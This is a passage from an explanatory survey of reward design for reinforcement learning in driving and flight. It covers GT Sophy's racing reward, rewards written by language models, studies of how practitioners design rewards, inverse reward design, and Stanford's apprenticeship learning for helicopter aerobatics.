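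When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties, the policies became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

### From defeat in July to victory in October

Four copies of GT Sophy raced four leading Japanese drivers on 2 July 2021 and lost by 86 points to 70. They won the rematch on 21 October by 104 to 52. The researchers made small changes to the reward in between, but Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the July defeat mainly to other faults:

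- One car spun because it switched in mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to a more cautious policy for traffic, which could not handle the car's speed. The researchers replaced the two with a single, deeper network.
- GT Sophy drove too slowly when an opponent was well ahead, because it had rarely practised in that situation. They added practice at catching up and removed an input that told it only whether any car was ahead.
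- GT Sophy braked when a human driver tried to pass it on the last lap. Its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once they fell behind, so the researchers trained it against better ones.

Experts helped with much of this work. A retired competitive player identified the situations most likely to decide a race, and the researchers built practice scenarios around them. Before the October match, a committee compared the saved policies in tests and videos, then had Polyphony Digital's test drivers race against the finalists. One reviewer for *Nature* criticized the claim that GT Sophy had learned from experience, objecting that human expertise was "seemingly used everywhere", from the reward to the choice of the final policy. The objection is also a fair description of what the reward needed to work.

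GT Sophy still had weaknesses in October. On the Sarthe track, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. It also tended to take the first chance to pass, even when its opponent had room to pass it again immediately. Another reviewer thought the passing reward encouraged this because it covered only a short time ahead. The discount factor supports this explanation. At 0.9896 per step and ten steps a second, it gives an effective horizon of about ten seconds, while a lap of Sarthe takes more than three minutes. The reward for following a rival now to make an easier pass on the next lap would therefore be discounted to almost nothing.

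### Rewards written by language models

According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), GT Sophy's reward took years of repeated design. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether foundation models, large AI models trained on broad collections of data, could do this work from a written description. Their system repeats the following steps:

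1. A person states the goal. In the main experiment it was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship".
2. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the goal and a list of the variables that the game makes available. It writes ten reward functions as computer code, each a weighted sum of simpler terms, and rewrites any that fail to run.
3. The program uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, described earlier, to score each reward against the choices made in previous rounds. It keeps the best five.
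4. It trains a policy on each of the five rewards for about a fifth of the usual time.
5. A model that can process images, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of policies using up to three minutes of video and data about the car's movements. It describes the driving in 15-second clips, and a language model reads the descriptions and chooses the better policy. A Bradley–Terry model turns the choices into a ranking.
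6. A person watches the winning policy and writes comments. GPT-4o uses the comments, the winning reward and a record of its training to write the next ten rewards.

After four rounds, Ma and colleagues trained new policies on the final reward for the full training time. They ran the whole process ten times and compared the results with policies trained on GT Sophy's current expert-written reward. In each test race, the car started last, behind 19 of the game's built-in drivers. A policy automatically counted as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars, or more time off the course, than any of five GT Sophy policies had.

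| Method | Runs within the limits | Runs that placed higher than GT Sophy | Best policy's average distance behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Ten rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy's expert-written reward | Set the limits | Not applicable | 318 m |

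The full system can therefore match or beat the expert-written reward, but most runs did not beat it. The limits favour GT Sophy because they come from its own policies, while picking the best of ten runs favours the new method. All the tests used one car and one track. They measured sportsmanship only by contact and time off the course, with no stewards judging the races, so a policy that blocked unfairly without touching anyone would pass.

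The models were most reliable at choosing between policies. GPT-4.1's choices agreed with those of people who knew the game 74 per cent of the time, while the people agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time. With video alone, GPT-4.1's agreement with them fell to 63 per cent. The filter in step 3 probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier choices to predict results comfortably better than guessing, and four rounds produced only 40.

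The models had more trouble choosing weights. All 200 of the rewards that Ma and colleagues analysed included terms for progress, collisions and track limits, much like GT Sophy's. With adjusted weights, nearly all of them could closely match the reward from the best run, so GPT-4o had usually chosen suitable terms but weighted them poorly. Reweighting did not always fix a poor reward, and in one case it improved the car's finishing position but increased its collisions. More than half of the rewards also rewarded the car for staying near the centre line, the same shaping that held back the racing cars in Knox and colleagues' audit.

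People still did much of the work. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, and without human comments only three runs in ten stayed within the limits. The researchers also prepared clear names and descriptions for the game's variables, and they reused the learning algorithm and most of the settings that experts had developed for GT Sophy. The search's four rounds of five policies required about four times as much training as one full GT Sophy run, which takes ten days on a dozen PlayStations. The experiment supports the conclusion that a person who can recognise good racing may no longer have to write the reward formula. This is narrower than the claim suggested by Sony AI's account of the work, that reward design can now be automated where people can state the objectives in words.

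Earlier systems needed either a numerical measure of success or more human judgement. Eureka (Ma et al.) trains policies on many model-written rewards, but it needs a formula to score the results, and that formula can be as hard to write as the reward itself. REvolve and AutoReward, which write rewards for autonomous driving, rely on people to assess each policy. VLM-RL uses a vision-language model's judgement of the driving as the reward, so engineers have no formula to read.

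The method can also produce driving that nobody had written a reward for in this game. It trained one car to race in reverse and another to drift as much as possible, each from a one-sentence description. People judged that both cars drove as described, although the researchers do not know how close either is to the best possible performance.

### Why racing is easier to reward than road driving

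Everyone in a race wants to finish sooner, so a designer can use progress as the main reward and rely on the race's rules to settle most other questions. A taxi passenger, by contrast, may prefer a slower, gentler trip, and the people outside the taxi gain nothing from its speed.

A race also takes place on a closed course with a known layout. GT Sophy had a precise map of the track and exact positions and speeds for nearby cars. Even so, the researchers did not use the same reward on all three tracks. Because Sarthe was so fast, they used a different off-course penalty there, added a collision penalty and removed the tyre-slip term. Public roads vary far more than these three tracks and include pedestrians, roadworks and drivers who are not racing.

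Crashes matter less in racing, too. GT Sophy trained for more than 45,000 hours of simulated driving, where hitting a wall damaged nothing. Swift's crashes could break a drone, but nobody was on board. Its 25 races covered at most 5.6 kilometres, and it lost eight of them to collisions, so it had at least one collision for every 700 metres flown. Swift still beat champions, though it crashed far more often than the drunk teenage driver in the audit's comparison, who crashed about once every 2,000 kilometres.

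In 2022, Wurman and colleagues thought that races between real driverless cars were still several years away. Euronews' *Can AI race like a human?* (2026) reports Europe's first autonomous race with several cars on the track, held in Italy that September. Racing real cars involves problems that the game left out. One of GT Sophy's reviewers, who had worked on full-size autonomous race cars, pointed out that tyre wear and track temperature change constantly during a real race.

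The problem of blame is closer to ordinary driving. A road car that yields to everyone will get stuck at busy junctions, while one that avoids only the collisions it would be blamed for may force others to brake. GT Sophy's combination of a small penalty for all contact and larger ones for clear faults might help. But its developers could test each version against expert drivers, let it hit their cars, and ask whether it had raced fairly, whereas a collision penalty for public roads has to be right before anyone gets hit.

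## What happens when specialists design driving rewards

GT Sophy's designers had years to tune its reward and could test the agent against leading drivers. Most reward design is less thorough. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 people who had designed a reward in the previous year, at two universities and in the AI research divisions of two large companies. They also watched 30 reinforcement learning specialists design a reward from scratch.

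In the survey, 22 of the 24 respondents had refined their latest reward by trial and error, as had all eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues. Most respondents judged a reward by watching what the trained policy did. Only two had used the reward formula to score example runs, although this kind of check has shown that seven published driving rewards rank a crash above a parked car.

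Between 13 and 20 of the 24 practitioners had seen their policy behave worse than they wanted after training. Thirteen had changed the reward because the policy stopped improving too soon, 11 had changed the learning algorithm or its settings for the same reason, and seven had closed a loophole. The exact total is unclear because these groups overlap (practitioners could give several answers), but only four reported no such problem.

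### Rating each moment instead of the whole run

The 30 specialists worked on a small puzzle called Hungry Thirsty, which has nothing to do with driving. A character moves around a grid for 200 steps, with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The specialists had 55 minutes to choose a learning algorithm and its settings, and to set four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

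Sixteen of the 30 submitted a reward that failed to describe the task, because its best policy was wrong in at least one layout. Twenty-five of the rewards worked when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 still worked when they were in opposite corners.

One participant's reward gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. These ratings are sensible, but a character that stays beside the water is usually only hungry, so it earns about 0.5 points a step without ever eating. Eating adds 0.5 points a step until the character is thirsty again about 10 steps later, for a gain of about 5 points. On the walk back to the water, the character is both hungry and thirsty, so it earns 0.55 points a step less than if it had stayed there.

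In the smaller of the two grids that Booth and colleagues used, the walk can be as short as three steps. The character then loses less than 2 points, so eating is worthwhile. On a nine-step walk, it loses about 5 points and has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food, so the best policy is to stay by the water and go hungry. The same participant said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

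In a study by Booth and colleagues, about 83 per cent of participants talked about how good or bad each condition was, while only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. All but one participant used shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from a plain reward of 1 point for each step without hunger. Roach's town-driving reward had a related weakness, because it gave full marks for speed to a car waiting at a red light.

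The study had no comparison group of non-specialists, so it can't show that training in reinforcement learning makes no difference. Most participants were also students working quickly. But the researchers had told them exactly what the character should achieve, and no one can state the goal of a driving reward that exactly.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Trial and error can fit a reward too closely to one learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting and measured its effect.

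The researchers tested 5,196 versions of the Hungry Thirsty reward by computer. With one version and a discount factor of 0.8, the character spent an average of 47 of 200 steps not hungry during training. Changing only the discount factor, to 0.99, reduced the average to 6. The researchers ranked all the versions under each setting, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they changed the learning rate, which controls how much each new experience alters the policy, the correlation was 0.11.

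Booth and colleagues also trained four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had written. The correlations between the algorithms' rankings ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The discount factor affects which policy is best for a reward, so some of the change in ranking is unrelated to how well an algorithm learns. Random differences between training runs also lower the correlations, and each reward had only 10 runs per setting. In one comparison using the same reward, one algorithm first averaged 46 steps without hunger and the other almost none. In a repeat with 30 runs, the averages were 28 and 3, so the gap was real but chance had made it look larger.

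Overfitting also appeared in the participants' own choices. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 (68 per cent) had rejected a reward that did better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. A rejected reward counted as better if it gave at least four more steps without hunger out of 200, and each had three chances to pass that test. When the researchers averaged the results over all three algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46 per cent) had overfitted.

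Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one to state the task and one as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. A driving team could then tune the second reward freely and still judge every car by the first.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Many of the Hungry Thirsty rewards worked in easy layouts and failed in harder ones. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed a way for a vehicle to allow for this. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and relies on it only for the kinds of situation the designer had in mind. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those situations:

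P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × E[w* · φ(ξ)]).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- w̃ is the set of weights in the written reward, and w* is the set the designer really wants.
- M̃ is the environment the designer had in mind.
- ξ is a drive or flight in that environment by a vehicle that follows the written reward.
- φ(ξ) lists how much of each relevant thing the trip contains, such as metres flown over woods.
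- w* · φ(ξ) multiplies each amount by its intended weight and adds the results, which gives the trip's true return. E is the average over possible trips.
- β is the designer's skill. At 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and at high values the designer nearly always writes one of the best.

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To turn the right-hand side into a probability, the program divides it by the total for all the rewards the designer might have written. It can then work backwards with Bayes' rule:

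P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) × P(w*),

where P(w*) is how plausible those intended weights were before anyone saw the written reward.

In a hypothetical example, a designer tests a delivery drone over fields and woods. Woods are a bad place for an emergency landing, so the reward deducts 3 points for each 100 metres over woods and 1 point for each 100 metres over fields. The drone can fly 600 metres over fields or take a 400-metre shortcut over woods. The field route scores −6 and the woods route scores −12, so the drone flies over the fields.

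The designer didn't think about water, so its weight in the written reward is 0. The intended weight might be 0, −1 or −5 points per 100 metres. The test area has no water, so the two routes are still worth −6 and −12 in all three cases. Let β be 1, and suppose the designer was choosing between two rewards, one that leads over the fields and one that leads over the woods. The probability of writing the first is

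e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹²) = 99.8 per cent

whichever weight for water the designer intended. The written reward therefore gives no information about water, and if the three weights were equally plausible before, they still are. It does give information about woods. If the designer had really wanted to deduct 3 points for fields and 1 for woods, the probability of writing this reward would have been less than one in a million.

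On its first delivery, the drone comes to a lake. It can fly 400 metres across the water or 900 metres around it, over fields.

| Intended weight for water | Cross the lake | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −9 |
| −1 | −4 | −9 |
| −5 | −20 | −9 |
| Average | −8 | −9 |

A drone that took the written reward literally would cross the lake. A drone that averaged the candidate rewards would also cross, because averaging produces another single reward and ignores the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the drone choose the route with the best worst case. Crossing could score as low as −20 and going round no lower than −9, so the drone goes round.

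This kind of planning needs a reference point, because only differences between returns matter. Adding a million points to every route under one candidate reward would not change how that reward ranks the routes, but it would keep that reward from ever being the worst case. The researchers got their best results by comparing each route with the average conditions on trips in the training environment.

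They tested the method on a simulated grid where the designer had planned for dirt and grass but the robot later encountered lava. A robot using the method entered the lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a program that classified the terrain. The program could mistake lava for the target, which hurt the literal robot's performance. The robot using the method had to infer the intended reward from terrain that the program had already classified, which was harder.

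In another test, two sensors agreed in training but disagreed later, and the robot chose a target that both recognised. The same reasoning could help with the motorway merge. On a quiet road, rewarding mean speed and rewarding short commutes both lead to merging, so a designer who had tested only there would have given no evidence about which one mattered. A cautious policy would avoid blocking the ramp, because blocking it scores well under only one of the two rewards.

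Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that caution also has a drawback, since a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method can't help if none of the candidate rewards is close to the intended one, and it has to solve many planning problems to compare them. The researchers also chose the written rewards themselves instead of asking people to design them, so the experiments did not test the assumption about how designers make mistakes. Booth and colleagues' results give that assumption some support, since most participants' rewards worked in the easy layout, though five failed there.

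### Finding situations that expose a fault

The drone's designer could say at once whether crossing water is acceptable, if someone asked before the first delivery. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a tool that chooses such questions for the designer of a simulated car's reward. The tool shows the designer a new traffic situation, the designer revises the reward to suit it, and the process repeats.

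The tool uses the formula above to maintain 500 candidates for the intended reward, favouring those that best explain what the designer has written so far. It then samples 64 traffic situations and works out how the car would drive in each one under each candidate. It shows the designer the situation with the largest expected information gain:

gain = H(now) − average H(after the designer's next reward).

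H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With eight equally likely candidate rewards, the entropy is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. If all eight make the car wait behind a slow lorry, the designer's response rules out none of them, so the gain is 0. If four make the car wait and four make it overtake, a clear response leaves four candidates and 2 bits of uncertainty, for a gain of 1 bit. Where plausible rewards disagree about what the car should do, the current reward has a good chance of being wrong, so the calculation can help find bad driving even though it doesn't measure it directly.

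Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution tried the tool. Their simulated car had to merge into the left-hand lane of a three-lane road with two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward had six terms: speed, control effort, lane position, closeness to other cars, closeness to obstacles, and staying on the road. The experts practised for 10 minutes, then designed rewards over four rounds with each of three methods for choosing the next situation. One method maximised information gain, another chose at random, and the third chose the most difficult situations, measured by how close the cars and cones were to the experts' car.

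To judge the results, He and Dragan counted seven kinds of violation at each time step:

- driving too fast
- driving too slowly, including reversing
- steering or accelerating uncomfortably hard
- hitting another car
- hitting an obstacle
- leaving the road
- entering the wrong lane while merging.

Maximising information gain led to the fewest violations on average in a separate set of test situations. Before revising the reward, the experts rated how the car drove in each proposed situation, and they judged its driving worse in situations chosen for information gain than in those chosen for difficulty. The difficult scenes were often repetitive and probably showed problems that the experts had already fixed. One of the most useful scenes in tests with simulated designers, by contrast, was a fairly empty road where the car crashed.

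Some of the faults the tool found broke none of the seven rules. In several scenes, for example, the car narrowly missed another vehicle. He and Dragan note that companies commonly search for situations that cause rule violations, and such a search would not have found these faults.

The results for experts are encouraging but limited. The paper reports a significance test for the simulated designers but not for the experts. The violation count also weights a moment in the wrong lane and a moment of collision equally, so fewer violations do not necessarily mean safer driving.

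It would also be hard to use the tool with reinforcement learning, because each round requires 32,000 plans (500 candidates in 64 situations) and training that many driving policies would be impractical. The simulated drives last only 10 time steps and their physics is simple, so a cloud computer can produce the plans in about four minutes. The tool also chooses only from situations that someone has made possible in the simulator. This simulator had no pedestrians, so the tool could never reveal that a reward had left them out.

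### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, described earlier, measures how well a reward's rankings match a person's and needs no set of candidate rewards. Muslimani and colleagues tested it in 2025 with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, again using Hungry Thirsty. The participants saw 12 runs supposedly ranked by a domain expert, but the ranking came from the task's own score. They then chose which of two ready-made rewards fitted the ranking better.

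| Information available | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Mental workload, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formulas only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Formulas and alignment score | 93% | 1.96 |
| Formulas, score and chart of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

More than half the participants did no better than guessing when they had only the formulas. The score clearly helped, but choosing between two rewards is easier than writing one. The study also left out the time a real expert would need to rank the runs.

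That work may be manageable, because in this small task scores based on 12 runs agreed closely with scores based on 1,200. The runs have to show different kinds of behaviour, because a reward that ranks drives perfectly on a quiet motorway may still fail at a junction. Designers can also use potential-based shaping without affecting the score if the drives in each pair start from the same situation.

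A reward can score fairly high and still have a serious fault. In the earlier driving example, the reward's only mistake was to rank a 10 per cent risk of crashing above staying parked. That is one wrong pair out of six, so the reward scores (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A designer therefore needs to check both the overall score and which pairs the reward gets wrong.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a newer method that derives the reward from comparisons and needs no simulated drives. Two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, first agree on a short list of things to measure. A program then makes up pairs of drives described only by their totals, such as one with 900 metres of progress and two near misses and another with 700 metres and none. A judge chooses the better drive in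 each pair, and the program fits the reward's weights to those choices. The drives in a pair differ in at most two measurements, which should make the trade-off easier to judge.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method on motorway driving, pandemic restrictions and insulin treatment. By the alignment score, the method's rewards were closer to the true reward than rewards a language model wrote directly. Giving the language model a very detailed description of the true reward often didn't help it write a better one. The choices in these experiments came from either a known reward formula or another language model, so the results do not show how well drivers or doctors would make the same choices.

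### What task knowledge, reward-writing skill and testing contribute

Skill in writing rewards should prevent the most common error in the Hungry Thirsty study, which was to score each moment separately without considering the total reward. A designer can catch this error before training by adding up the points for staying by the water and for going to eat. Overfitting takes more work to detect because the designer has to train again with another algorithm or different settings. Specialists still make both errors, so they also need to run these checks.

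Neither check reveals that a reward omits something important, so someone who knows the task has to notice. A pilot would probably ask about water before the drone reached the lake, and Neuroflight's team knew to worry about hot motors. Testing can help experts notice omissions by showing them situations they had not considered. He and Dragan's method lets designers add a new term when a situation requires one, then reinterprets their earlier rewards with that term included.

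Tests also depend on someone knowing what to measure. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which language models write and revise rewards for simulated robots. The rewards supplied with the robot tasks had loopholes themselves. Simple scripts could score well by making a humanoid robot meant to walk or crawl hop backwards or rock in place. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

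Watching the robots did not reliably show how well they had done. Two of the researchers watched videos of the results and rated whether the robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the official scores for simple arm movements, but only 0.36 for tasks that involved helping patients. The researchers suggest that this is partly because contact force is hard to see. A video of Neuroflight's drone would also not have shown the temperature of the motors.

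## Learning a helicopter's reward from an expert pilot

An expert pilot can often fly a manoeuvre without being able to describe it as a formula. Between 2003 and 2010, Andrew Ng and his colleagues at Stanford University tried to use this kind of skill on real helicopters. They began with a reward they wrote by hand and ended with one based largely on recordings of an expert's flights.

### Hovering with a hand-written cost

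A helicopter is hard to hold still because its controls have side effects. The spinning main rotor twists the body in the opposite direction, so a tail rotor pushes against the twist. The tail rotor's push also makes the helicopter drift sideways, so it has to lean slightly to stay in one place.

The pilot has four controls. Two tilt the main rotor, one changes its thrust, and one changes the thrust of the tail rotor. The pilot must use these to manage six quantities, three for position and three for orientation (roll, pitch and heading). A helicopter that has drifted left must roll right to come back, so it cannot stay level while correcting its position.

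In 2003, Ng, Kim and colleagues, in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to hover a Yamaha R-50, which was 3.6 metres long and cost about $70,000. They built a simulator from 339 seconds of a human pilot's flying and trained the network there. The cost at each step was

α₁(x − x*)² + α₂(y − y*)² + α₃(z − z*)² + α₄ẋ² + α₅ẏ² + α₆ż² + α₇(h − h*)².

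Here x, y and z are the position, ẋ, ẏ and ż are the velocity, and h is the heading. A star marks a desired value, and each α is a weight. Other squared terms penalised large control inputs. The formula has no term for roll or pitch, so the network can tilt the helicopter as much as hovering requires.

The weights trade off against one another. Suppose the helicopter starts 2 metres from its target and loses points each second equal to its squared distance from the target in metres, plus c × v², where v is its speed in metres per second. If it flies back at a constant speed, it loses 8/(3v) + 2cv points in total. This loss is smallest at 1.15 m/s when c is 1 and at 0.58 m/s when c is 4. A larger penalty on speed makes the return gentler but leaves the helicopter out of position for longer.

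Ng and colleagues chose weights that made the reward terms roughly equal in size. This rule was convenient and required no view of what good flying is, but it was enough for hovering. The network kept the helicopter stable on its first flight and held it steadier than a pilot trained and licensed by Yamaha.

The same penalty would have worked poorly for following a path. The usual way to make a hovering controller follow a path is to move its target along the path, but the helicopter always lags a little behind. If it stays 3 metres back, it is penalised for 3 metres of error at every step, even when it is exactly on the path. Ng and colleagues saw that this "fake" error could make the helicopter fly more aggressively and worsen its other errors, so they measured its distance from the path instead. A helicopter that stopped on the path would then have had no position error, so they also rewarded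 progress along it, using the potential-based shaping that Ng had helped to devise. The retrained network flew three manoeuvres from the hardest class of a model-helicopter competition.

### Finding weights that explain a demonstration

Hovering has an obvious target, but many tasks involve trade-offs that even a competent person struggles to put into numbers. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive but did not believe they could confidently write a reward for driving well. They proposed apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward.

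Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = w · φ(s).

The list φ(s) measures features of state s that might matter, such as whether the car has just hit something or which lane it is in. The list w holds their unknown weights in the reward. If μ(π) is the average total of each feature over a drive by policy π, with later moments discounted, then the policy's average return is w · μ(π). Two policies with the same average totals therefore have the same average return, whatever the weights are.

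The method runs in a loop:

1. Start with any policy and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, because otherwise multiplying them all by ten would widen the margin for free.
3. Stop if the widest margin is below a chosen tolerance.
4. Otherwise, train the best policy for those weights, measure its feature totals and go back to step 2.

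In an invented example, a pilot hovers a helicopter. The two features are drift from the target and control effort, each averaged over the flight on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Flight | Drift | Effort | Score with first weights | Score with second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Starting policy | 0.90 | 0.00 | −0.83 | −0.67 |
| Policy trained on first weights | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.26 | −0.67 |
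| Policy trained on second weights | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.10 | −0.34 |

The starting policy leaves the controls alone and drifts away. The weights that best separate it from the pilot are −0.92 for drift and +0.39 for effort, which is positive because the pilot moves the controls more than the starting policy does. Training on these weights produces a policy that moves the controls frantically. The next weights must give the pilot a higher reward than both policies, and the best ones are −0.75 for drift and −0.66 for effort. The policy trained on them flies almost like the pilot. No allowed weights can separate it from the pilot by more than 0.045, which is within the tolerance of 0.05, so the loop stops.

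The final policy is useful even if the learned weights are wrong. If the pilot's real weights were −0.9 for drift and −0.1 for effort, the pilot would score −0.21 and the final policy −0.22. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds with performance close to the expert's on the expert's unknown reward. The proof requires that reward to be a weighted sum of the chosen features, but it doesn't require the expert to be perfect.

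They tested the method in a simple motorway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, which included avoiding collisions and hitting as many cars as possible. For each style, they ran 30 rounds, looked through the resulting policies and picked one. The chosen policies reproduced all five styles.

### Many rewards fit the same flight

The weights from the driving test mostly made sense. Collisions had a weight of −0.08 for the careful driver and +0.23 for the one who was trying to crash. But another driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, and the collision weight for that style was slightly positive, at +0.01. The crashes were a side effect of staying in the lane, and the demonstration did not show whether the driver wanted them.

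More data of the same kind would not remove this ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, because it makes every policy equally good. Adding a potential to a reward, as described earlier, leaves the best policies unchanged, so every reward that fits has infinitely many variants that fit equally well. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards for which a given policy is the best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about the best behaviour does not identify the reward behind it.

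This matters mainly when someone reuses the reward elsewhere, because any reward that produces the right flight is good enough for repeating the task the vehicle was shown. For example, the middle-lane driver's weights could send a car towards other vehicles on a road where it could stay in its lane without hitting any.

### Flips, rolls and funnels in 2006

The Stanford team next tried aerobatics with a smaller, 13-pound competition helicopter. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a reward with 24 features: the squares of the errors in the helicopter's motion, position and orientation, of the control inputs, of the changes in those inputs, and of the errors accumulated over time.

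The researchers recorded a pilot's flight and ran the inverse reinforcement learning loop to find the 24 weights. The intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. The hovering example suggests this is because the loop learns from policies trained on bad guesses, one of which rewarded frantic use of the controls. Such a policy does no damage in a simulator but could crash a real helicopter.

They therefore kept the idea but adjusted the weights by hand. After each attempt, they found the features on which the controller differed most from the pilot and raised or lowered those weights, which took only a few rounds. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated during its flips, unlike when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty for changing the inputs.

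Without that penalty, the controls switched rapidly between high and low values, much like the motor commands of the drone that overheated. But a flip requires some fast changes, and penalising all of them would discourage the manoeuvre. Abbeel and colleagues therefore first calculated the inputs that would fly the flip in still, predictable air, then penalised only changes in how far the controller's inputs departed from that plan.

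The team also used the pilot's flying to build its simulator. For flips and rolls, the data came from five minutes of upright flight in which the pilot swept each control through a range of movements. For funnels, in which the helicopter flies in a circle at a steep tilt with its nose or tail towards the centre, the pilot also flew the manoeuvre itself.

The real helicopter flew flips, rolls and both kinds of funnel autonomously in November 2006, according to Stanford University's list of the project's videos. In a tail-in funnel of twelve circuits, its typical position error was 1.5 metres, which an expert pilot could match for only one or two circuits. But the team later described the flips and rolls as novice-level.

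### Inferring the path the pilot intended

A reward for following a path is only as good as the path, and up to this point engineers had written the paths for flips and rolls by hand. This failed for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter hangs with its tail towards the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Its pitch, thrust, and horizontal and vertical motion all affect one another, and despite extensive attempts the team never wrote a path that the helicopter could fly.

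Replaying the pilot's stick movements would not have worked either, because wind gusts differ between flights, according to New Atlas' *Robotic helicopter teaches itself how to fly aerobatics*. The researchers also could not copy one of the pilot's flight paths, because even an expert drifts and makes mistakes during aerobatics.

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) reasoned that a pilot who repeats a stunt makes different mistakes each time, so several flawed flights together contain information about the flight the pilot intended. Averaging the flights moment by moment does not recover the intended one. If one flip runs half a turn ahead of another, one helicopter is upright when the other is upside down, and the average describes neither flip. The averaged path may also be physically impossible.

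They treated the intended path as hidden and each recording as a distorted copy of it:

recorded state = intended state at the matching moment + slow drift + random error.

The intended path also had to roughly match a model of how the helicopter moves. The program alternated between aligning the recordings with its current estimate of the path and re-estimating the path from the aligned recordings. To align each recording, it stretched and squeezed the timing, using a technique from speech recognition.

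The researchers used knowledge the pilot could put into words as well as the demonstration flights. A good flip, roll or tic-toc stays in one place, and a good loop lies in a vertical plane. They added these statements as extra evidence about the path, each with a margin of error, because a helicopter cannot flip perfectly on the spot. If "stay in one place" had been a separate term in the reward, they would have had to weight it against the other terms. Instead, it helped determine the target path, and the program could depart from the advice where the physics required.

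The program also used the aligned recordings to correct the simulator. Its basic model left out the airflow around the helicopter, and its predictions of vertical acceleration were sometimes wrong by as much as three times the acceleration due to gravity. In the aligned recordings, the same errors appeared at the same points in the stunt, so the program could learn a correction for each point.

### New stunts in under an hour

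*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010) describes the full procedure. The pilot flew a stunt about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so. The program inferred the stunt's path from these flights, and the reward penalised departures from it. The controller replanned the next two seconds of flight 20 times a second. If the flight was not good enough, the team used its data to improve the model and tried again. Teaching the helicopter a new stunt took less than an hour.

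The tic-toc worked on its first flight. In rolls, the helicopter's position varied by about 2.3 metres, compared with 4.6 metres under the older method, which used a hand-written path. In a routine of many stunts flown in quick succession, the typical position error was 3.29 metres on the first attempt and fell to 1.75 metres after the model learned from the helicopter's own flights. The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

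Abbeel and colleagues also found that a fairly wide range of reward functions worked well once the path came from demonstrations, which had often not been true of hand-written paths. They think this is because the helicopter could fly the inferred path almost exactly. When a path is flyable, the helicopter can keep all its errors small at once, so the weights in the reward function matter little. They matter more when the path is impossible to fly, because they determine whether the helicopter sacrifices accuracy in height, position or tilt.

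This method differs from the one Abbeel and Ng published in 2004, which used inverse reinforcement learning to extract a reward's weights. The later method extracts a path, and engineers still choose the weights for following it. This suits aerobatics, where a good flight looks much the same every time, but would not suit a motorway, where the traffic is different on every drive.

### What the pilot could not supply

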